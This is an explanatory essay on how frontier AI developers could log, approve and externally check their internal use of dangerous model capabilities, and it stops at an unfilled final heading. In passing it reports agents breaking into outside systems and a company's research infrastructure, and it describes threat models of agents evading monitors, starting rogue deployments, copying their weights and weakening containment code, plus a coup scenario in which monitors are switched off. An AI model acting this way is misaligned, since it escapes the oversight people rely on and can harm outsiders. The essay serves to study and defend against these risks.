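# Logging and Oversight of AI Developers' Internal Use of Dangerous Capabilities

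## Internal use of hazardous AI capabilities

Internal use of an AI model is any use of it by or within the company that developed it. This includes an engineer having the model debug a program, as well as work that an AI agent starts by itself on the company's servers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. This section concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have their strongest models before anyone else does. Some of those models have hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon.

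AI regulation has concentrated on the model versions that reach customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace that emphasis to product law, which is based on the assumption that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale. But a developer's own staff can use the same dangerous capabilities earlier and with fewer restrictions. Should the company record those uses, and who else should see the record?

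Audit logs and monitors come up in nearly every proposal for overseeing internal use. An audit log is a company's record of who used a system, when, for what stated purpose and with what result, kept so that others can check it. A monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that reads sessions and flags those that need attention.

### How internal use differs from public use

Before a company releases a model, it usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds content filters and restricts what customers may do. Its own staff often work without some of these safeguards. Researchers in particular use helpful-only models, which have not been trained to refuse, because they learn little from a refusal when testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The company also knows who its employees are and controls the computers they work on, so it can accept risks with them that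 it would not accept with anonymous customers.

A helpful-only model is just as useful to a malicious insider as to an honest one. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems, including executives. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two things a malicious insider might do: have a model hand over its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a foreign government, or strip out its safety filters and direct it to run a large cyberattack.

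Customers and employees differ in their access to a model as well as in the safeguards applied to them. Customers use an interface that meters and logs their requests and gives the model few permissions. According to Kwon and Casper, the same model inside the company may read private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. An employee could cause harm with such a system deliberately, or accidentally through badly written instructions.

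Internal work also shapes the next model. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of the released product because choices made inside the company determine what the public gets and when. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model doing this internal work could distort safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison its successor's training data if it had harmful goals or an attacker had compromised it.

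Finally, an internal model has no outside users to notice problems. Nor does it attract the complaints, independent research, press coverage and attention from competitors that a released model attracts regardless of what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American practice in the nuclear industry, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and in the drug industry, where companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

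AI models can harm outsiders even when only their developer uses them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that writes standards for controlling AI, made this point to the publication Transformer after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. He compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

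Developers do oversee some internal use, though. OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has committed to keeping centralised logs that reveal concerning behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite both as evidence that companies can disclose such arrangements without giving away much. Outsiders mostly have no way to find out how well the arrangements work.

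### Four kinds of internal use

It helps to sort internal uses by purpose, because a record that makes sense for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

Developers try to measure a model's dangerous abilities before customers or thieves get hold of it. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face were being tested on their skill at cyberattacks. They were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI was running them without guardrails. Such a test is meant to elicit hazardous behaviour, so a monitor that only looks for attack code will flag every session. The reviewer needs to know what the test allowed and whether the model stayed within those limits.

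**Research and engineering** make up most of developers' internal use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated that agents completed without help 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch training runs and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models. Few of these tasks require a hazardous capability, but a model that is good at breaking into computers still has that skill while doing them, and it has access to the company's most sensitive systems.

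**Defensive security work.** Companies use models to find weaknesses in software and to test their own defences. The best-known case is Anthropic's use of its model Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's September 2026 *Research acceleration* describes another. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI rebuilt the environment under tighter restrictions. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for experiments with its then-unreleased Astra models went to testing the new safety and security measures. Defensive work is hard to tell from an attack by looking at the session alone, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it.

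**Business purposes.** Lawyers, recruiters and sales staff use the models too. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85% of their model output with Codex, its coding agent. Most business use is harmless office work, but using the models to investigate staff deserves more thought.

In February 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leaked to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team fed published articles about the company's internal affairs into the model, which had access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. The model then suggested files or channels that contained the published information and showed who could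 open them.

The evidence for this is thin. The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what made the version special or whether it ever identified a leaker. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Faces Internal Conflict Over Adult Content Feature* repeats The Information's report, so it does not corroborate it.

The case matters for oversight because the company was the user and its own employees were the targets, even though searching email is far less dangerous than building a weapon. If the report is right, a log that only OpenAI's security team could read would have done little to protect those employees.

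### Which models count as internally deployed

Writers disagree about which models a rule on internal use should cover. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization", which excludes a model once the public can use it.

Charnock and colleagues reject this. They count any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, whether or not the public can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They argue that the important facts about internal use, such as how much autonomy a model has and what controls surround it, do not change when the model is released. They would use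 a separate term, "unreleased models", for problems specific to systems that only the developer has. For example, outsiders can hardly judge how much damage a thief could do with a model if they have never seen it.

Applying both definitions to ordinary cases shows how far apart they are.

| Case | Available only inside the company? | Privileged task? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Yes | Yes |
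| A publicly available model launches a training run | No | Yes |
| A special in-house ChatGPT searches staff messages for a leaker | Yes | Probably not |
| A publicly available model drafts a sales contract | No | No |

The second definition is better for research and engineering, since companies do so much of that work with models that customers can also buy. An episode at OpenAI also supports this choice. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power that went to Astra fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI reported that increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures show how quickly work can move to models that a rule for a single model doesn't cover. However, they cover only one type of training workload,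 and moving work to less dangerous models may be what the restriction should achieve.

The privileged-task test also has a gap, since it can miss the leak search. Tracking down a press source does not, on any natural reading, shape research or infrastructure, so a company could in good faith leave it out of a report on privileged tasks. The broad sense of internal use, any use by or within the developer, covers all four rows of the table. However, it would also bring a great deal of harmless office work into the record, and a company would need some way to give the hazardous sessions closer attention.

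### How long and how much

AI companies usually use a new model internally for weeks or months while they test and adjust it before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced cyber-offence capabilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

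Companies can now get a lot done in six weeks with AI agents. OpenAI reported that until June 2026 its research agents worked fewer hours than its human researchers. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At that rate, one researcher's agents would do about 240 workdays of work in six weeks, roughly a person's working year.

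Spending has risen just as steeply. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day.

Anthropic's numbers are of the same order. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company disclosed that the value of its internal use of its Claude models first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, as Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It is also based on list prices, so a move to more expensive models would raise it even if staff ran no more sessions. Claude's share of the company's code is a simpler measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts that share at a low single-digit percentage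 before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, and the filing puts it above 90% in September.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The estimate doesn't separate internal use from the other two, and training alone could account for much of the total.

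None of these numbers measures how much internal use involves a hazardous capability, because they count all sessions alike. They are also incomplete. OpenAI notes that its September metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change so fast.

People cannot read everything that a developer's AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all the output of their own agents. Oversight at this scale has to rely on software for most of the reading and reserve human attention for a small part of it.

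### From approval to outside check

Suppose a security engineer wants to use a helpful-only model to attack a copy of the company's network. Overseeing that job takes six steps. First, someone other than the engineer decides whether to approve the job and within what limits. The strictest form of approval is multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more named people to approve an action before it can proceed. The next step is logging. A log is most useful if it is tamper-evident, which means that others can detect any deletion or change, including one by an administrator or an executive.

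Monitors then scan the sessions, and people review what the monitors flag. The scope of this review depends on coverage, the share of all internal use that the company logs or monitors. If the model finds a working attack, the company also has to decide who may keep it, whom to warn and how soon.

The last two steps involve people beyond those who did the work. In an internal-use risk report, the developer describes the risks from its own use of a model and the safeguards it has in place. An auditor or evaluator from outside the company then checks those claims. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the internal models and the systems around them. For the engineer's test, the outside assessor therefore needs to see the approval and the log as well as the report.

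## The case for and against recording and reporting internal use

Approving, logging and checking internal use place some burden on a developer. Whether that burden is justified depends on what people want the developer to do, which may be to keep records, to show them to an outsider such as a regulator or auditor, or to publish part of them.

Keeping records, showing them to an outsider and publishing them each need a separate argument. A company has reason to keep records even if everyone trusts it, because its managers cannot otherwise know what thousands of agents did last week. Showing the records to an outsider makes sense only if the company might misjudge its own risks or hide them. Publishing them requires a reason for the public to know what a regulator already knows. The strength of an objection also depends on the practice. The fear of losing trade secrets, for example, is a serious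 argument against publishing a log but hardly one against keeping it.

### Misuse by staff and by leaders

An employee might misuse a helpful-only model for money, out of conviction, or on behalf of a foreign state. A log may deter that employee, and it helps investigators if misuse occurs. Executives are a harder problem because they have authority over the people who read the log.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme version of this problem, asking how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the large-scale consequences of advanced AI.

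Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace these people, and a company could run millions of copies.

Davidson and his co-authors expect access to the best systems to narrow at the same time. Rising training costs will leave fewer companies able to compete. Those companies will keep the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design, from the public and eventually from many of their own staff. A chief executive may escape these limits by demanding unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal risk. Once AI systems do the research, few human researchers will still need the strongest models.

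A leader with sole access to superior cyber abilities could hack a country's automated weapons, disabling some and taking over the rest. Sole access to strategic abilities could help a head of state weaken the courts and the legislature step by step, with AI planning the campaigns, alliances and legal manoeuvres. The plotters would not need to control everything, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

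Keeping a dangerous model from the public is ordinary safety policy. It stops many criminals from using the model, but it also concentrates the model's power in fewer hands. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share dangerous capabilities with auditors, several parts of government and other trusted parties. If a developer doesn't share a capability, those parties should at least be able to monitor its use, with access to the logs and transcripts.

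Even if the model refuses harmful requests and a monitor watches live, there are reasons to log everything. One is that misuse may show up only as a pattern over many sessions, each of which looks innocent. This can happen outside security work too. Lobbying, for example, is legal, so a single session spent on it may not stand out. Another reason is that some legitimate research looks exactly like misuse, and strict refusals would block it. To test whether auditors can catch a model with a hidden loyalty, for instance, a team has to build such a model. Forethought suggests allowing this kind of work by default, logging it and later comparing it with the person's official duties. Jobs that use a lot of computing power could require more sign-offs and closer review.

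No one knows how likely such a coup is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the probability at about 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up". He also said that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks.

The coups report appeared in April 2025 and concerned AI far more capable than any that existed then. Part of what it described has since happened. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. But as Charnock and colleagues note, Anthropic disclosed the model's jump in cyber ability before any release, which a company plotting a coup would be unlikely to do. When Forethought was writing, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, but California and New York have since passed laws that call for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The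 worst scenarios remain some way off, because AI companies still employ human researchers and armies still consist mostly of human soldiers.

The argument for records holds even without those scenarios, because an executive who wants to use a model against a rival, a regulator or an employee has the same advantage over the people who are supposed to stop him.

### Agents acting on their own

Internal use can also harm outsiders even when nobody in the company intends it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued this in January 2025, when safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that approach suits cars and toys because the buyer bears most of the risk.

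METR argued that a powerful model can be dangerous before its release. It warned that thieves could steal the model, staff could misuse it, or an agent might pursue a goal that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers the company doesn't control. Some of this could happen during training, before any pre-release test. METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strict precautions long before anyone deploys their results. It recommended testing models before widespread internal use, monitoring that use and telling the public how the company manages the risks.

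In April 2025, Steven Adler reviewed AI companies' public statements in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (Adler, 2025). He concluded that the companies were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests, largely without monitoring them. An agent that helps write the code confining it could weaken that code and escape. Adler wanted companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs afterwards for signs of deception and follow up on what they found. He thought they would soon also need systems that could intervene while an agent was still working.

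Adler compared AI companies to biology labs, where a pathogen may leak if the air pressure is wrong. A reader objected that test-flying a new aeroplane was a better comparison. Adler replied that he wanted to convey that containment might fail permanently. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, he made the aeroplane comparison himself.

His description of the industry is now out of date. It relied on companies' silence, which was weak evidence even in 2025, since a company can monitor its agents without announcing it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes frontier companies doing roughly what he asked for. Separate AI models read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity, which people then examine. It is unclear how much of all internal use this covers.

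METR's argument, by contrast, has gained support. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. Based on that access, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust against the company's countermeasures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

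METR's assessment was a judgement about what agents could do, not a report that it had found a rogue deployment, but it drew partly on a practical test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to launch such a deployment unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security systems. The Hugging Face break-in came four months after METR's assessment.

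This is mainly a reason to keep records. If an agent tries to hide its actions, the company can reconstruct them only from a record the agent could not change.

### Risks that outsiders cannot see

A company that moves fast gets most of the benefit, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, so even an honest company may accept more risk than the public would. This is the main reason to involve someone from outside the company. METR adds that developers who build models in secret expose people to danger without their knowledge or consent.

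Officials also need facts about internal use to judge the danger. If a regulator learns that agents at one company typically run for days without a person steering them, it can estimate how far a mistake might spread before anyone catches it. Charnock and colleagues also expect an outside audience to improve behaviour, citing research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit.

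None of this requires a company to publish its logs. METR's example of something the public should know is that image generators without safeguards can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know this may fall for such pictures. To warn them, a company only has to say what its models can do, not who used them or when. Similarly, Forethought would give trusted outsiders the details of who uses the most sensitive systems, for what and with how much computing power, and give the public a redacted version. The case for publication is good for capabilities, safeguards and rules of use, but a raw log would help a thief far more than an ordinary reader.

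### Objections to reporting and record-keeping

Much of the organised opposition formed around SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

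Trade secrets were one concern. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) warned of competitive risks from the timing and scope of the bill's transparency reports. This concern is reasonable, because a rival that learns how a company divides its computing power, or which model family an internal system belongs to, may find out about a new training run well before release. It may also learn where in the training process AI agents do the work. If the rival sees a big shift towards internal use, it may speed up its own AI research in response, which would be bad for everyone.

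Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish rounded or relative figures, delay some of them, and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They point out that Anthropic has already said that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That example is limited evidence, because a company volunteers the figures that make it look good. But the basic reply works, because most of the commercial danger comes from publication, and a confidential report avoids most of that danger.

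Disclosure could also help attackers. The software trade group BSA objected that making developers publish their safety and security protocols might create new security risks. Those protocols were to cover, among other things, how a company protects the weights of unreleased models from its own insiders. METR concedes that transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security and that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection. An AI agent trying to evade its monitors could also use a published description of them.

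Companies should be selective about which details of their safeguards they publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the specific monitors and filters that catch violations. Details of the monitors and filters should go only to trusted reviewers over secure channels. This leaves the public less able to judge the safeguards for itself, which seems unavoidable.

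The critics got much of what they wanted in California. Lawmakers dropped the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments of internal use and instead had developers send confidential summaries to the state. CTA had also criticized a requirement for third-party audits, citing concerns about their feasibility, scope and privacy risks, and the final law does not mandate outside evaluation.

A full log would hold, in one place, working attack code, the prompts that produced it and the names of the people who know how to use it. Spies would badly want the log, and each copy a company gave to an outside party would be another they could steal. This risk is a reason not to follow Forethought's advice to share transcripts with several trusted parties. It is a weaker reason not to keep a log at all, since companies that monitor their agents already hold the transcripts. Companies can also store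 the dangerous content separately from the basic record of who did what and when, and let outsiders inspect that content on the premises instead of giving them copies.

Staff also have reason to worry about logging, because a record of everything they ask a model would reveal their mistakes, their private questions and perhaps their plans to report wrongdoing. Forethought's version would be more intrusive than most because reviewers would also see each user's role and duties. OpenAI's reported search for leakers suggests that an employer might use such a log to identify them. A company can reduce this risk by having software do most of the reading and by forbidding the use of oversight logs for ordinary personnel matters. Employees would find that rule much harder to trust if the security team alone controlled the log, so an outside check would protect staff as well as the public.

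Another objection is that these requirements could hinder research. CTA predicted that SB 53 would create an "unworkable compliance regime" and drive innovation out of California. Forethought admits that many of its proposed security measures could reduce productivity, and that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Of these measures, logging followed by later review probably disrupts researchers least, because they can keep working while the system records what they do. Prior approval is more disruptive because they have to wait. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of reporting to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models, but they did not measure the time or money involved, so neither side has good numbers.

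The most damaging of these objections is that recording and reporting may produce paperwork and change nothing. METR's account of its own review supports this concern. Any of the four companies could withdraw without a public announcement at any point before approving the use of its information. The companies could also redact details, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

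A duty to report can backfire by giving a company a reason not to look too hard, since it must disclose whatever it finds. The company may also point to a competitor with weaker controls and declare its own good enough.

Charnock and colleagues answer that developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework that regulators can later hold against them. I think this is too optimistic, because a written promise is of little use to a regulator who cannot check whether the company kept it. Their examples of outside testing are more persuasive. Besides the weaknesses found at Anthropic, British and American government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and found ways around them, which helped the companies strengthen the filters. A report alone would not have produced these benefits, which came from letting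 outsiders attack the systems.

### Leaders who switch off the log

The hardest objection is that the people best placed to misuse a model can also turn off the logging of its use. Alex Kastner made this objection in the most detail, in a scenario for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group.

The story takes place in 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive fears that the government will take control away from him. He has a helpful-only model, and their conversations aren't logged. With its help, he works out that the company's automated monitors are the main obstacle to making its AI secretly loyal to him. He tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the access he still lacks. He has certain monitors and logs temporarily disabled, and his agents then corrupt the training of the next model. By the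 time the government sets up an oversight committee, the AI advising the committee is already loyal to him.

In this scenario, the plotter succeeds only if his company has a commanding lead, its methods reliably give models the goals it wants, and nobody can detect those goals. Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI does not take over. These estimates are also guesses. But getting rid of the log requires no future technology, only a plausible excuse and obedient staff.

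Forethought replies, first, that many people who would abuse power are opportunists who act if they get an easy chance. If nobody has unmonitored access, many of them will never act. Second, removing a control is harder than never adopting it. Other powerful people may stand to lose from its removal and resist, and a government customer would have to agree to any change in its contract. A leader also has few excuses for removing a control that barely slows anyone down.

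The point about opportunism seems right for smaller abuses, such as an executive using a helpful-only model to dig into a critic's past. Nobody knows what share of serious abuses recording and reporting would prevent, and Forethought says only that it might be possible to head off most coup attempts this way. These measures would not deter a leader who has already decided to misuse the models.

Whether removing controls arouses suspicion depends on who is watching. At OpenBrain, employees see the controls removed but believe the cover story. A leader could also leave the log running and have himself exempted from it, which fewer people would notice than a shutdown. As agents take over more of the company's work, fewer employees will be left to notice either.

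So having to remove the log deters a leader only if someone he cannot instruct or dismiss would find out. Automatically notifying an outside body whenever logging stops or anyone receives an exemption would meet that condition. Kastner would also hold the chief executive to the usual access limits, including multi-party authorisation, and wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee before AI systems become able to conceal their goals. Davidson suggests that companies deposit copies of their model weights in a secure place outside their control, so that investigators can examine them years later with better tools. The same could work for logs, because a leader cannot delete a copy he does not control.

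An outside copy of the log still cannot show sessions that were never logged. Davidson's advice to monitor all large uses of computing power looks more promising for detecting them. Runaway agents and an executive's secret project would both need a lot of computing power, and an inspector could compare the amount the company used with the work recorded in its log.

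## Approval before a hazardous capability is used

Approval comes before a job runs, while a log helps after someone has used the model. Approval also makes the log entry easier to judge, because a reviewer can compare what happened with what the company allowed.

Suppose a security researcher at a frontier developer wants to use a helpful-only model to find flaws in an open-source library that thousands of companies build into their products. The job is worth doing because criminals may be looking for the same flaws. A model that refuses to write attack code often can't show that a suspected flaw is real. But if the job succeeds, the developer will have a working attack on all those products.

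### What triggers a request

No company can have a person approve every use. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026, all on research or engineering tasks. Approval has to be limited to a small, clearly marked part of that work.

The model version can be a trigger for requiring approval, because an unreleased model may have abilities that nobody has measured. Other triggers can include missing safeguards, a hazardous task, or a connection that lets the model affect the outside world, such as internet access or control of laboratory equipment.

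A company can detect most of these automatically, because its own systems control which model runs, which filters are on and whether the network is open. The exception is the task, which the company mostly learns about from the user, and someone planning an attack can call it debugging. It therefore makes sense to require approval for any use of a helpful-only model, whatever the stated task. The library job would then need approval even if the researcher described it as maintenance.

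The network setting also needs checking. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, had broken into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic now asks evaluators to run such tests without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and says it follows the same practices internally. An approver could ask for the result of that check instead of accepting the researcher's word.

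### What the request must state

The researcher's request should name the model version, the safeguards that will be off and the people who will run the job. It should explain why a model with its safeguards on wouldn't be enough. It also has to define the target precisely enough for a reviewer to check, such as "a copy of version 4.2 of the library, on an isolated machine" rather than "open-source security", which would cover almost anything.

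The developer can then give the same scope to the model and its monitor. Anthropic wants every prompt in a cyber evaluation to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It recommends phrasing the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. A monitor given the scope can end the run if the model goes outside it.

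Two further checks from Anthropic's guidance suit the library job. The researcher should first have the model try, under close supervision, to escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. The researcher should also confirm that the task is possible, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

### Who decides

Separation of duties means giving different people the power to request access, approve it, switch it on and check how it was used, so that a dishonest researcher would need an accomplice. For the library job, the researcher would request access, a security lead from another team would approve it, an administrator would switch on the model, and someone who works for none of them would read the log.

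Multi-party authorisation uses software to require at least two approvers. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to use it for access to model weights. Anyone who wanted access would have to confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the work required.

Those plans were meant to stop someone from stealing a model. They would not stop an employee from having the model write an attack through the company's ordinary internal interface, which doesn't require access to the weights. For the library job, the rule would have to cover the session itself. Two approvers who report to the researcher's manager add little protection if the manager wants the job done.

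Tiered access keeps the number of requests manageable by sorting people and teams into groups with different standing permissions. Anthropic's 2024 plans for outside partners based such permissions on how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its purpose was. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists manual vetting of users whom Anthropic exempts from its filters. Such vetting settles whether a person can be trusted with a type of work but not whether a particular target is acceptable, so a vetted researcher should still need approval for the library job, though perhaps a quicker one.

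### Limits and expiry

The approver might give the researcher two weeks, a fixed amount of computing power and one copy of the library on a machine without internet access. Any working attack code would go into restricted storage. The permission should also lapse if the company replaces the model, because a newer version could do things the approver did not consider.

Similarly, under American chemical rules, a manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance before full approval can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency for an exemption. The application must state the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people exposed and how long the test will last. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use these limits as a model for internal AI use. They suggest expiring access tokens, caps on how fast a user can send requests to a model, and automatic lockouts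 for users who break the rules.

Expiry dates on approvals add little work. A researcher who needs more time can renew in a few minutes, and the approver can then ask what the model has found so far.

### Emergencies and executives

Waiting for a second approver could do more harm than letting one person decide. For example, attackers may start exploiting a flaw in a software library on a Saturday night, when the second approver is unavailable until Monday. Hospitals and technology companies handle such emergencies with "break-glass" access, which lets someone bypass the normal rules but leaves a conspicuous record.

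In an emergency, an on-call security lead could grant access to a hazardous model for a few hours. The system would notify the other approvers at once, and someone who took no part would review the case on the next working day. Logging would stay on throughout so that the reviewer has a record to examine. If the same team declares an emergency every week, either the normal procedure is too slow or the team is avoiding it.

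Executives should have to file the same request as everyone else. A chief executive's request should go to a board committee or an outside body, because the usual approvers work for the chief executive. Emergency access is especially risky because an executive can declare an emergency and few employees will argue. One safeguard would be to bar executives from granting themselves emergency access.

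### Approving the model itself

Before anyone can ask to use a model, the company has to decide whether to make it available internally. Stix and colleagues focus on this earlier decision. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

One proposal would create two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced model before internal use, set up the technical restrictions and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide whether the company may use the model. If the board approves, it would also write the internal usage policy, which lists who may use the model, for what purposes and under what conditions.

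Staff such as security researchers with clearance might get full access, while product and sales teams might get limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable, and staff would need training before getting access. The policy would also cover AI systems that use other models. Once the model was in use, the board could review usage daily and audit permissions, especially after a near miss.

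Stix and colleagues would prefer a board of independent experts from outside the company. For models that matter to national security, they suggest that government officials could fill the role. They admit that an outside board's effectiveness depends on its authority, since a company may be able to overrule or disband it.

The proposal is better suited to deciding which teams get a model than to deciding whether to approve the library job. Security researchers would be in the group with full access, so the job might go ahead without anyone checking its target. The board also couldn't review dozens of such requests a week in a meeting meant for discussing new models. It would have to delegate them and check a sample.

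### What company policies say

AI companies' published safety frameworks cover when a model is too dangerous to release in more detail than who may use it inside the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, comes closest to calling for an approval system. It sets a threshold for models that could replace the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Under the policy, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe once that threshold is passed. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

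However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. Its own plan for the same threshold is to keep centralised logs and have AI search them for problems. This would help catch misuse, but it does not require anyone to get approval before using a hazardous capability.

The difference became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and that it said it was still evaluating the implications. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to an earlier version of the policy, arguing that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less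 is by its own account not doing enough.

Anthropic has a procedure for approving models. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers a review that takes place before internal deployment. The board and a separate trust have to give explicit approval only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. These procedures don't specify whom the security researcher should ask about the library.

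*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the other companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capabilities needed security controls during development and further safeguards before deployment. "Critical" capabilities required safeguards "even during the development of the covered system, irrespective of deployment plans". Stix and colleagues point out that the framework also applied to significant agents that OpenAI deployed only internally. OpenAI's confinement of Astra in August 2026 fits this approach.

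Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in September 2025, set thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. A model that was good only at finding software flaws might not have triggered such a review.

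Meta promised in its framework to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The framework was also the most direct about access, limiting a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. It did not specify which tasks these people could use the models for.

### How biology laboratories do it

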